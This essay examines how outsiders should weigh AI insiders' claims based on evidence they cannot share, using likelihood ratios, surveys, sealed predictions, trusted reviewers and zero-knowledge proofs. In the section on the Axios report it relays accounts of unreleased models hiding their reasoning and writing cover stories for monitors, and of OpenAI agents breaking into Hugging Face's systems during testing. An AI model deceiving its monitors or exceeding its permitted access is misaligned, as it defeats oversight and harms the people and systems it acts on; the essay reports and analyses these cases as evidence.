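This is the closest available comparison of insiders and outsiders, and the insiders appear to have done better. That may be because they had seen unreleased models. But they also had commercial reasons to promise fast progress, and people who always promise fast progress will look well informed whenever progress is fast. Outsiders who took the public trend seriously did well too. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published after he had left OpenAI, described an unusually rapid path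 to AGI, and Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90% of its pace.

In *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute found no systematic differences between the forecasts of industry professionals on its expert panel and those of computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. The few industry professionals with access to secret results may still have an advantage, but the finding suggests that working in the industry isn't enough by itself to change what someone expects.

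A fairer test would give insiders and outsiders the same questions before the answers were known, as the intelligence study tried to do, and combine each group's forecasts by the same method. Insiders could also be compared with AI systems, the best of which now forecast about as accurately as superforecasters, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). If insiders couldn't beat a system that had only public information, their access would be worth little on those questions.

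### From fast progress to catastrophe

If someone has been right about the speed of AI progress, others have some reason to listen to their view of the risk, because most forecasters think that speed and risk are connected. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid enough that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

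These numbers show how much a good record of predicting the speed of progress should move a listener. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, treats all other outcomes as slow, and accepts the panel's two figures should put the risk at 3.6%. If a well-informed engineer persuades them that rapid progress has an 80% chance, they should raise their estimate of the risk to 8.4%. The engineer might put the risk itself at 70%, but her record on speed doesn't justify that figure. Nearly all of the gap between 8.4% and 70% depends on what she thinks very capable AI would do, which her record doesn't cover.

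Smaller disasters might eventually provide the missing feedback. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If several such events occur, we could see which forecasters anticipated them and which warning signs they relied on. Those records would still concern accidents from which the world recovered, but they would be more relevant to the question than scores on mathematics tests.

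### How listeners respond to secrecy and confidence

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2013) reports three experiments about American foreign policy in which people took secrecy as a sign of quality. In one, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when they made recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another, they read two real government papers from 1995 on whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between other countries (described in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, The New York Times). They rated a paper as better when they believed it was secret. Participants also tended to think decisions wiser when the same supporting information was labelled secret.

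Governments keep some information secret because it is accurate and valuable, so before reading a document a person may reasonably expect more of it if it is labeled secret. Once they have read it, they can judge much of its quality directly, and the label should matter less. The participants had the text in front of them, but the label still affected their ratings. Someone who hears a report of unshareable evidence has no text to read, so they can't use the evidence itself to correct an inflated first impression.

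These experiments concerned governments, and people may think differently about AI companies. The reason for secrecy also matters. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* found that people generally disliked secret talks between governments, but were more tolerant if the talks involved sensitive information than if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. An engineer who says that her evidence would help terrorists may therefore get more credit than one who says that her employer won't let her speak, although outsiders can check the employer's rule far more easily.

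Anonymous hints can also be persuasive. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments, on nationally representative samples, in which information from unnamed officials could increase support for military action. People took the hints as a sign that the action was succeeding. The public can't look up an unnamed source's record, so these respondents were giving weight to speakers whose reliability they could not judge.

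Confidence also persuades listeners when they can't see a speaker's record. In a 2013 study by Sah, Moore and MacCoun, confidence helped accurate advisers and hurt inaccurate ones when people could see how accurate they had been. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers were more persuasive whether or not they were accurate. People were also less willing to pay to see a confident adviser's record. A listener who finds an engineer's certainty convincing therefore has more reason to check her past predictions.

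## What changes when many people report hidden evidence

In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. The report relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. How much more weight a listener should give them than a single engineer depends on where they got their evidence and how they came to be quoted.

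### What the sources disclosed

The sources said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

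Mills didn't identify the sources, describe particular tests or say how many employees "many" meant. Some sources worked outside the two companies. The two dozen sources were also describing a debate, and an employee can truthfully report that half her colleagues are frightened while thinking that they are wrong. The number of sources is therefore better evidence that many employees are worried than that the models are dangerous.

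An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In the replies Mills quoted, neither spokesperson denied that staff were worried.

Some of the account didn't depend on anonymous sources. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself had described an unreleased model in August that showed a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Listeners could therefore be fairly sure that stronger models existed, but they had much less evidence about how hard those models were to control.

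Some of the insiders believed that researchers could solve the control problem, while others weren't convinced and wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. If people on both sides describe the same failures, their descriptions are more credible, because someone who wants to continue training has little reason to exaggerate the danger. Their disagreement is also a reason to doubt that the hidden evidence settles whether anyone can solve the problem.

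### Separate evidence and shared evidence

In the single-speaker calculation, the engineer's report has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises a listener's probability from 10% to 31%. Suppose a colleague makes the same report, and the same four numbers apply to him. If each ran a separate test and neither influenced the other, the listener can multiply the two ratios to get 16, which raises the probability from 10% to about 64%.

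If both have seen the same test result, multiplying is a mistake. Either the strong evidence exists and both have it, or it doesn't and neither does. The probabilities of hearing both reports are then:

```
if the claim is true:    0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.385
if the claim is false:   0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.066
```

The ratio is about 5.8, and the listener should go to 39%. The table shows what happens as more people speak.

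| Speakers | Ratio if their evidence is separate | 10% becomes | Ratio if they share it | 10% becomes | Chance that the shared evidence exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 31% | 4 | 31% | 74% |
| 2 | 16 | 64% | 5.8 | 39% | 98% |
| 3 | 64 | 88% | 5.99 | 40% | 99.9% |
| 24 | 280 trillion | almost 100% | just under 6 | 40% | almost 100% |

The second speaker makes the listener nearly certain that the evidence exists. Further speakers who have seen the same evidence add almost nothing, because the remaining doubt is about whether the evidence is misleading. For example, a faulty test that fooled one careful engineer could have fooled all twenty-four.

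A listener often can't tell whether two speakers share their evidence. If they are equally likely to share it or not, the correct ratio is about 7.8, which raises a probability of 10% to 46%. This is closer to the result for shared evidence than for separate evidence, because people who have seen the same thing are more likely to report it together.

Mills' sources talked about two companies. If everyone at each company relied on the same body of evidence, and the two companies' evidence was separate, the ratio could reach at most 6 × 6 = 36, enough to raise a probability of 10% to 80%. That may still be too high, since a test of OpenAI's model is only indirect evidence about Anthropic's.

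The two companies' staff may also have been reacting to the same event. During testing earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), a source told Axios that this incident started a broader change in thinking at the AI companies. To the extent that employees were worried because of the break-in, their reports gave no new evidence about the models to anyone who had already read about it.

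People who have never met can still rely on the same method. In an example from Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, millions of people judge the sex of chickens by the way they strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. They all look at one chicken and call it male. A listener should be 90% sure that it is male, just as if only one of them had spoken. Similarly, if Anthropic and OpenAI test their models in the same way, a flaw in the method could produce false alarms at both.

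### Whether dependent opinions add weight

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a layperson should side with the larger group when experts disagree. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they always agree with him, but their agreement gives a layperson who has already heard from him no further reason to believe him.

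His argument for this uses likelihood ratios. When a second person agrees with a first, the listener multiplies the first person's ratio by another one, which is:

```
Pr(second agrees | first believes it, and it is true)
-----------------------------------------------------
Pr(second agrees | first believes it, and it is false)
```

A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the follower's agreement adds no weight. The same is true of someone who agrees 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same in both cases. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A second person's agreement adds weight only if that person is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong.

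Kelly reached a similar conclusion, writing that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". He quoted the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly everyone of his generation who had studied at Oxford accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while most who had studied at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe that this was an accident. Kelly argued that someone who already knows a teacher's opinion learns little from the students' opinions, though he didn't think that following a good teacher made the students unreliable.

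In *When experts disagree*, Coady argued that Goldman's principle was not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relied on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that people can depend on a source and still use their own judgment. Barnett explains her view with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad checks the answer before writing it down, it is more likely to be right than an unchecked one. If he checks only that Beth is good at logic, his copying is still some evidence that she is. Lackey agreed that Chad's answer would add nothing if he merely parroted hers.

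Barnett replied that the value of agreement depends on whether we could have predicted it. If Chad always goes over Beth's answers but never changes one, we know beforehand that he will agree, so his agreement adds no support. If he has a 50% chance of catching a mistake, his agreement adds support because he might have disagreed.

The two sides disagree less than it first appears, since both accept that a second person who really checks is worth hearing. Goldman had already allowed that someone can add weight by hearing another person's reasons, looking for objections that person missed and still agreeing. Total independence isn't necessary either. Jaksland used theorems about voting to show that a group can be more reliable than its average member when its members depend on one another only moderately.

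The engineer's evidence alone could justify a ratio of at most 6. Suppose a colleague examines the same test and would find the fault in half of the cases where the result is misleading, but would never reject a sound result. The probability of misleading evidence that passes his check is then 0.05 instead of 0.1, so the ceiling rises to 12, which is enough to raise a probability of 10% to 57%. One such colleague should move a listener more than twenty who had read the result and believed it.

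It would therefore help to know how many of Mills' sources had examined the test results themselves, and how many had looked for mistakes. A journalist could ask each of them what would have made them disagree.

### Three ways a count can mislead

Staff persuade one another. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, as writing that executives and senior researchers who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. Private remarks may be more candid than public ones, but they can also spread fear to people who have seen no evidence. If a colleague would repeat the engineer's warning 80% of the time whether or not it was true, the two warnings together still have a ratio of only 4.

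Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher named Marks as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Senior employees may be more concerned because they see more results. Or they may have spent longer among worried colleagues, or joined early because the danger already worried them. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what they have seen.

People who aren't alarmed have little reason to call a journalist. Suppose ten engineers each run a separate test, and two report strong evidence of danger while eight say nothing. A listener who hears only about the two would raise their estimated probability of danger from 10% to 64%. But each silence has a ratio of 0.57 in the original calculation, so counting all ten engineers gives a combined ratio of 0.18, and the listener's estimate should fall to about 2%.

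That would be too harsh if the engineers were afraid to speak. If each of them were a tenth as likely to make a report, with or without strong evidence, the eight silences would hardly matter, and the listener's estimate should move to 57%. The agreements that OpenAI once made departing staff sign are a reason to think some people with evidence kept quiet. To interpret two reports from ten engineers, a listener needs to know how freely the other eight could have spoken.

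The number of people Mills approached is also unknown. If Mills had picked thirty employees at random and twenty-four had said the models were unsafe, that would suggest most of the staff thought so. If twenty-four out of six hundred had said it, the worried employees might be a small minority. A reporter who keeps calling until she has two dozen sources will have that many in either case. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a group of 500 employees with no strong evidence would produce about 25 reports.

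Other outlets can make the count seem larger by repeating a story. In four experiments described in *The Illusion of Consensus*, people were as confident in a conclusion when the apparent agreement came from one primary source as when it came from several independent ones. Ten articles based on Mills' report all rely on the same two dozen sources.

Knowing who signed a statement solves only part of the problem. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. A copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. All but 267 gave their names, so outsiders could look up their jobs and past statements. But the list doesn't show how many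 people saw the statement and declined to sign. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, which probably made it easier for their staff to sign. The signatories also made a modest request, that the US government help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, so a person could sign without believing that any existing model was dangerous.

### Counting everyone

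A survey of all staff with access to the models would be much more informative than reports from volunteers. Suppose 400 people have access and 240 answer, of whom 150 say that the company can't safely release its strongest model. The true share of the 400 who think so could be anywhere from 38% to 78%, depending on what the 160 who didn't reply think. If 360 answered and 225 said the same, the range would shrink to between 56% and 66%. The proportion of worried replies is the same in both surveys, but selection could distort the result much less when more people respond. Anonymity should help raise the response rate and make the answers more honest.

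How people are asked also matters. In a February 2026 report on its models' risks, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described several faults with the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest answer available on the key question was "<50% chance", so a person who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was almost zero. Anthropic also told respondents in the survey that it would use the results as a main input for "ruling out" a higher level of risk, which may have encouraged reassuring answers.

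Five of the 16 participants at first gave a more alarming answer. Anthropic contacted those five for clarification, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but noted that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. A newspaper report may include too few people who aren't worried, but in this survey Anthropic questioned only the worried participants a second time.

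METR accepted that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests. It recommended including more participants, using neutral wording, and either offering an answer such as "<1% chance" or letting participants give any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to describe what access participants had to the model and for how long.

A survey run by outsiders avoids pressure from the employer but makes it harder to know who is answering. AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees, offers an anonymous survey to staff at six leading AI companies. The survey doesn't record internet addresses, and respondents needn't name their employer. To keep out impostors, it includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer. Its other questions are about how staff raise concerns and what stops them, so the answers could help listeners judge how much to infer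 from silence. But any employee of the six companies may take part, so calculating a response rate would require knowing how many had received the invitation.

A survey designed to weigh hidden evidence would also ask respondents which tests they had seen firsthand, whether they had checked the results, and whether they had been worried before talking to colleagues. The company could publish the totals without revealing what any test had found. If 200 worried employees had all relied on the same test, listeners would know to treat their answers as little more than one report. The answers would deserve far more weight if the employees had relied on a dozen different tests and many had looked for faults in them.

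## Ways to check hidden evidence without publishing it

A survey of staff can show how many are worried and which tests they rely on, but not whether the tests were sound. Somebody has to check at least part of the evidence to determine that.

A check can make listeners more confident that the evidence exists and that it isn't misleading. In the four-number calculation, the engineer's report raises a listener's probability from 10% to 31%, and proof that she has strong evidence would raise it only to 40%. If the check also caught nine in ten cases of misleading evidence and never rejected sound evidence, passing it should raise the probability to 87%.

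In a 2022 exchange on LessWrong about researchers who keep dangerous ideas secret, one participant listed three ways to convince outsiders that a secret idea is real. The researcher can demonstrate what the idea can do, let a third party evaluate it privately, or do public work that is impressive in the same way. Other methods range from a single sentence from the speaker, which proves almost nothing, to a mathematical proof that a computer can check.

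### Saying how much is hidden

The simplest method is for forecasters to say how much of their view rests on reasons they won't share, as a participant suggested in the 2019 thread on Taylor's essay. A forecaster might attribute 40% of her case to undisclosed technical views and 60% to base rates and other general considerations. The participant thought that naming the types of reasoning would have very little downside.

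Forecasters' reports would be more useful if they gave two probabilities, one based on all their evidence and one on public evidence alone, instead of the percentage of their reasons that they can share, which is hard to use. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving within ten years and adds that public evidence alone would have led her to 30%. Her hidden evidence moved her odds from 3:7 to 3:2, so she is giving it a likelihood ratio of 3.5. Listeners can argue with her public reasons for the 30%, and they know how much she is asking them to take on trust, though they still have only her word that the hidden evidence exists.

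Even a hint that a secret exists can reveal information. Another participant recalled that the United States justified the Space Shuttle as a way to save money, although the figures obviously didn't support this. The Soviets assumed that a rational government must have some secret use for it, and built a copy to be ready. If one had existed, they might have found it just because they knew to look for it.

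### Comparable public work

A speaker can also publish work similar to what she is hiding. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other targeted a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. When the company said in December that it had found further weaknesses it wouldn't describe, outsiders already knew it could find weaknesses of this sort.

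A record of confirmed claims is better still. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and that all of them were real. Since none of the 112 was false, the underlying rate of false reports is probably below 3%. If Anthropic then says it has another such bug in Firefox that it can't describe yet, people should believe it. The record is much less relevant to claims about other kinds of discovery, such as a flaw in the mathematics of encryption.

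Public work is evidence of a speaker's ability, but it doesn't show what she has done in private, and it is often less comparable to the hidden work than it looks. The participant who listed the three methods observed that many people in AI claim to have important secrets and have fairly impressive achievements, but that these fall far short of making it plausible that they know how to build AGI. The participant thought that, without better evidence, outsiders should put the chance that a particular researcher has such a secret at about zero.

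### Sealed predictions

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone with the file can quickly recalculate the hash, but nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file or find a second file with the same hash. A speaker can therefore write a prediction in a file, publish the hash today and publish the file later. If the file matches the hash, readers know that she had written those exact words by the date she published the hash. When the prediction is short, such as "AGI in 2028", a reader could hash likely guesses until one matched, so the speaker should add a long string of random characters to the file before hashing it.

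Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic used this method when they announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of them, so describing the rest would have helped criminals. The researchers instead published 15 hashes of reports and working attacks, including attacks on web browsers and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. They promised to release each document within 135 days of telling the software's owners about the flaw.

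Hashes prove very little until somebody opens the files. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that the files "could be empty". Their promise to open the files in a few months, rather than the mathematics, gives some reason to believe them, because they risked embarrassment if they had nothing.

A dishonest forecaster could also seal many predictions and open only the best. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so someone who sealed every set could later produce a perfect forecast. To rule this out, a speaker should publish all her hashes in one place and promise to open every file by a stated date.

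An engineer who expects an AI catastrophe because of something she has seen could seal her reasons together with predictions about the next few models, such as which safety tests they will fail and how. A sealed prediction that AI will kill everyone would be useless, because nobody could check it if it came true. Within a year or two, her predictions about models would give listeners the start of a record showing whether her hidden evidence helped her predict anything.

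### Demonstrating the result but not the method

Some discoveries are easy to demonstrate. The cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The researchers can share their code so that anyone can confirm it recovers keys and signs messages.

Researchers can demonstrate that they can break a signature scheme without handing over their code, which would reveal the method. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret key signs messages and everybody else can verify the signatures. A sceptic could create a new key, keep the secret part private, and ask the researchers to sign a message the sceptic chooses. If they succeed, they can evidently forge signatures, and the sceptic has learned very little about how they do it.

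The sceptic should set the task, because a speaker who chooses her own demonstration can show one success and hide many failures. Anthropic had two of its models try to turn known flaws in Firefox into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. A video of one successful attack would have looked much the same for either model, so a listener should ask how many attempts it took.

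Other discoveries can't be shown this way, such as the attack on AES, a subtler gain in speed that nobody can confirm just by watching it run. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* says that a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, can help in such cases. Human experts must still check that the verified theorem is the one the researchers say they proved.

### A trusted reviewer

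A trusted reviewer can look at the hidden evidence and tell others their conclusion without revealing the evidence itself. One participant in the 2019 thread doubted that any one person is trusted by everyone, but thought a speaker and a listener could instead find someone they both trust.

Suppose a reviewer examines the engineer's evidence and would confirm it 95% of the time if it were strong and 5% of the time if it weren't. His confirmation should move a listener from 31% to 39%, almost to the ceiling of 40%. If he would have confirmed anything she showed him, the listener should stay at 31%. To move the listener beyond 40%, the reviewer also has to look for faults in the test and say that he looked.

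A reviewer's verdict is also worth less if the speaker chose which files to show or could have blocked an unfavourable verdict. Anthropic hired security contractors to check the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview reported. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level of it in 98%. Because Anthropic paid them, their agreement alone would deserve some caution. But Anthropic also sends the reports to the software's maintainers, who have no reason to accept bugs that aren't there.

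### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, someone can show that they know the solution to a problem without revealing it. Suppose Maria has coloured a complicated map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, and Tom doesn't believe her. Maria swaps the colours at random, for example turning every red country blue and every blue country red, and covers the whole map. Tom picks two neighbouring countries and she uncovers them. If their colours match, he has caught her cheating. If they differ, she covers them, swaps the colours again and lets him pick another pair.

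If Maria is bluffing, at least one pair of neighbours must match. On a map with 100 borders, Tom has at least a 1% chance of catching her each round, so her chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is at most about 1 in 23,000. Tom never learns the colouring, because he sees only two different colours each round, and they change each time. The method also works for any other problem whose solution a computer can check quickly, because computer scientists can turn any such problem into a colouring problem of this kind.

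Google used a zero-knowledge proof in March 2026 to back a claim about elliptic curve cryptography, which protects most cryptocurrencies. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush and colleagues (2026) calculated that a quantum computer could break the 256-bit version with fewer than 1,200 logical qubits (units of quantum memory protected against errors) and 90 million Toffoli gates, a basic but resource-intensive operation. They withheld the circuits, the step-by-step instructions for the computer. According to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, the proof let outsiders verify the estimates without learning sensitive details of the attack. The proof didn't show whether anyone could build a computer that could run the circuits.

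Even a zero-knowledge proof depends on ordinary software. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits exploited a flaw in Google's program to produce a proof that appeared to show a circuit with 8.3 million operations, compared with 17 million in Google's. Until Google fixed the flaw, someone could have forged a proof of a result they didn't have. Google's scientific claims were unaffected.

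*Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that others had matched and improved on the hidden circuits within about two months. That gave outsiders another reason to believe Google, although Google's announcement may have helped them by showing what was possible.

The larger difficulty is that most evidence isn't mathematical. The forum post *Transferring credence without transferring evidence* imagines someone trying to convince a doubter that the Moon exists, using a photograph that also shows things that must stay hidden. A zero-knowledge proof would need a program that both people agreed could recognise a picture that ought to make the doubter more confident. The poster had no idea how to write one for a photograph, and an engineer's reasons for expecting an AI catastrophe are even harder to put into mathematical form. The replies mostly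 suggested bets or trusted third parties, and one commenter thought that very few beliefs could be translated into mathematics in a way nobody could game.

### MIRI's undisclosed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the earlier example of secrecy about evidence that is dangerous to publish, could use few of these methods. In November 2018, MIRI (2018) announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called this the most extreme reaction yet to the question of how open AI research should be.

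MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about what it would mean to aim a powerful AI at a chosen goal. It kept research secret partly because a better theory might be dangerous. The theory might turn out like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster, or like probability theory, which helped people invent image-recognition programs even though nobody developed it for that purpose. MIRI thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind an insight was. Its researchers had also noticed themselves flinching away from ideas that might prove dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms where everyone knew that nothing would get out.

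The other reasons had little to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas took time. It compared its work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism but couldn't put it in a form others could easily use until James Clerk Maxwell wrote the equations. So outsiders had no reason to infer from the policy that MIRI had already discovered something dangerous. But MIRI did report that none of its researchers expected the hidden new research to fail soon, and that some hoped it would eventually make it possible to solve every basic problem in aligning AI, which means making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

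MIRI conceded that the policy would make it harder for potential donors to know whether its work was worth supporting. It expected to feel the full effect of this, but thought it could manage because money had become less of a constraint. It could demonstrate little of its progress, which it admitted showed up mainly in abstract arguments. The best public evidence was its earlier work, such as a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

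In December 2018, a reviewer who compared AI safety charities for donors found MIRI's secrecy policy very awkward. MIRI expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019 and had published almost nothing in 2018. It might have been doing vital secret work, but it might also have produced nothing worth publishing, or its staff might have enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets. Giving on trust would make donors easy for charlatans to exploit, but refusing to give would push researchers to reveal dangerous ideas for money. The reviewer suggested that major donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to smaller ones. MIRI hadn't told the reviewer of any such arrangement.

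In the 2022 exchange, one participant instead proposed giving such researchers something like academic tenure based on their public work, but not trusting their opinions or following their instructions when these rested on work they hadn't shared. The participant who listed the three methods did not object, but thought nobody should plan on a particular person having a particular secret without good reason to believe it.

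This is a sensible division, because a donor can tolerate being wrong more often than a follower can. Someone who thinks a secret project has a one-in-ten chance of success may reasonably fund it, as an investor backs ten companies and expects most to fail. But it would be foolish to reorganise a research field, or a country's laws, around a conclusion with the same chance of being right.

The research fell short of the hopes of 2018. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that in 2021 and 2022 it had been looking for more promising plans and giving the research it began in 2017 only smaller-scale support. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly acknowledged in 2022 that MIRI had not solved the alignment problem. MIRI deserves credit for saying so, and research can fail without anyone having exaggerated. But donors had to wait for MIRI to tell them. If MIRI had sealed a few predictions in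 2018 about what the research would achieve by 2020, and opened them in 2020, outsiders could have seen much earlier that the research was falling behind.

MIRI still asks donors for some trust. In its appeal for funds, MIRI (2025) repeats a colleague's joke about being on a salary because they couldn't show the value of their work within a single hour. It also points to results donors can see, including published alignment research, an AI governance team's work, and a book.

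### The cryptography announcement

In December 2026, outsiders learned of a secret discovery about encryption, and a government agency confirmed it within a day. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported the first official warning. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) covered the British response. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then gave their own account.

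| Who spoke | What they vouched for | What they withheld |
|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies, 2 December | AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use, with no "immediate and widespread threat" | Any details of the discoveries |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), 3 December | The discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, with no immediate threat | The algorithms, whether the threat involved quantum computers, and who made the discovery |
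| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Each had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, which don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers | The algorithms, their methods and the exact dates |

The British prime minister's office also agreed with the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

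Review worked here largely because experts could check the finding. Cryptographers can follow the mathematics behind a claimed weakness, test it on a smaller version of the system or verify a formal proof, and they normally agree on whether the claim holds. The NSA and the NCSC specialise in this work. The agencies also had different interests from the companies. An AI company may gain from seeming to have a powerful model, but a security agency that endorsed a false discovery would lose credibility and push organisations into needless expense.

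The agencies weren't completely disinterested. The NCSC already wanted organisations to adopt the new standards, and its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery showed that its deadlines "aren't optional". But he didn't bring the deadlines forward, and he told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. Someone who wanted to use the discovery to frighten people would probably have done the opposite.

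The three statements in the table also aren't three separate checks. Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Martin's report leaves open whether British experts repeated the NSA's analysis or relied on it. The companies had consulted the US government closely about what to disclose and when. The companies' separate discoveries are better evidence, because two competitors are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, but they didn't say they had found the same weaknesses.

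Confirming that a discovery is valid doesn't tell people how much it matters. The three US agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but on the same day the NSA separately called the discoveries a "significant threat" (The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026). Both statements could be true. An unrelated theoretical attack on the newer standards, which Anthropic had published two days earlier, added to the confusion. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) wrote in *The world is not ending* that the apparently mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how severe the threat was.

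### Hunches about catastrophe

Of all the evidence of catastrophe, secret test results about an AI model most resemble the cryptography case. If an engineer says a model hid its reasoning from the people monitoring it, an outside reviewer can read the records, repeat the test and look for faults in it.

Companies have often kept that kind of review in-house. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". It removed some passages from the public version because they could help people misuse the model or would reveal commercial secrets, but showed them to its internal Stress-Testing Team. That team works for the company whose model it was assessing, so its approval should reassure outsiders less than the NCSC's statement did, however competent the team is.

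Even a perfect review of the tests would settle only part of the question. Cryptographers who examine the same attack will agree on whether it recovers the key, but AI researchers who read the same records may agree that the model deceived its monitors and still differ tenfold on the chance that such models will kill everyone, because there is no accepted method for estimating that chance from evidence of deception. If a reviewer declares the engineer's fear of extinction "valid", he is mostly adding his own opinion to hers. If her fear is only a feeling built up over years of work, she has no file to show him, and listeners have to rely on her public work and record of predictions.

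A reviewer could help more by publishing his own probability of catastrophe from before and after he read the file. If he moved from 5% to 15%, his odds rose by a factor of about 3.4, and listeners can see from this how strong he found the evidence, whatever they think of his starting point. Two reviewers would be better, one who began as a sceptic and one who was already worried. If both moved up by a similar factor, the strength of the evidence probably doesn't depend on the reader's sympathies. If only the worried one moved, the evidence may persuade mainly people who already believed the conclusion.

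## How a researcher who disagrees should respond

Few researchers will get to read the engineer's file. But a researcher who disagrees with her has two advantages over a legislator. He has formed his own view of the public evidence, so he can tell whether her report conflicts with something he has good reason to believe. He also knows the field well enough to question her about the evidence she can't share and to notice when an answer is evasive or wrong.

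He also has a view to defend, and people easily think poorly of evidence they haven't seen. Philosophers disagree about how far someone in his situation may trust his own judgment over hers.

### The dean and the detectives

In one of the two cases Feldman argued from, two people look out of a window at a university quad. They have similar eyesight, and each knows the other to be honest. One seems to see the dean standing in the middle of the quad, where he often is. The other seems to see nobody there. Each has a reasonable belief until they speak. Feldman thinks both should then suspend judgment, because one of them is either seeing things or missing something, and neither has any reason to think it is the other.

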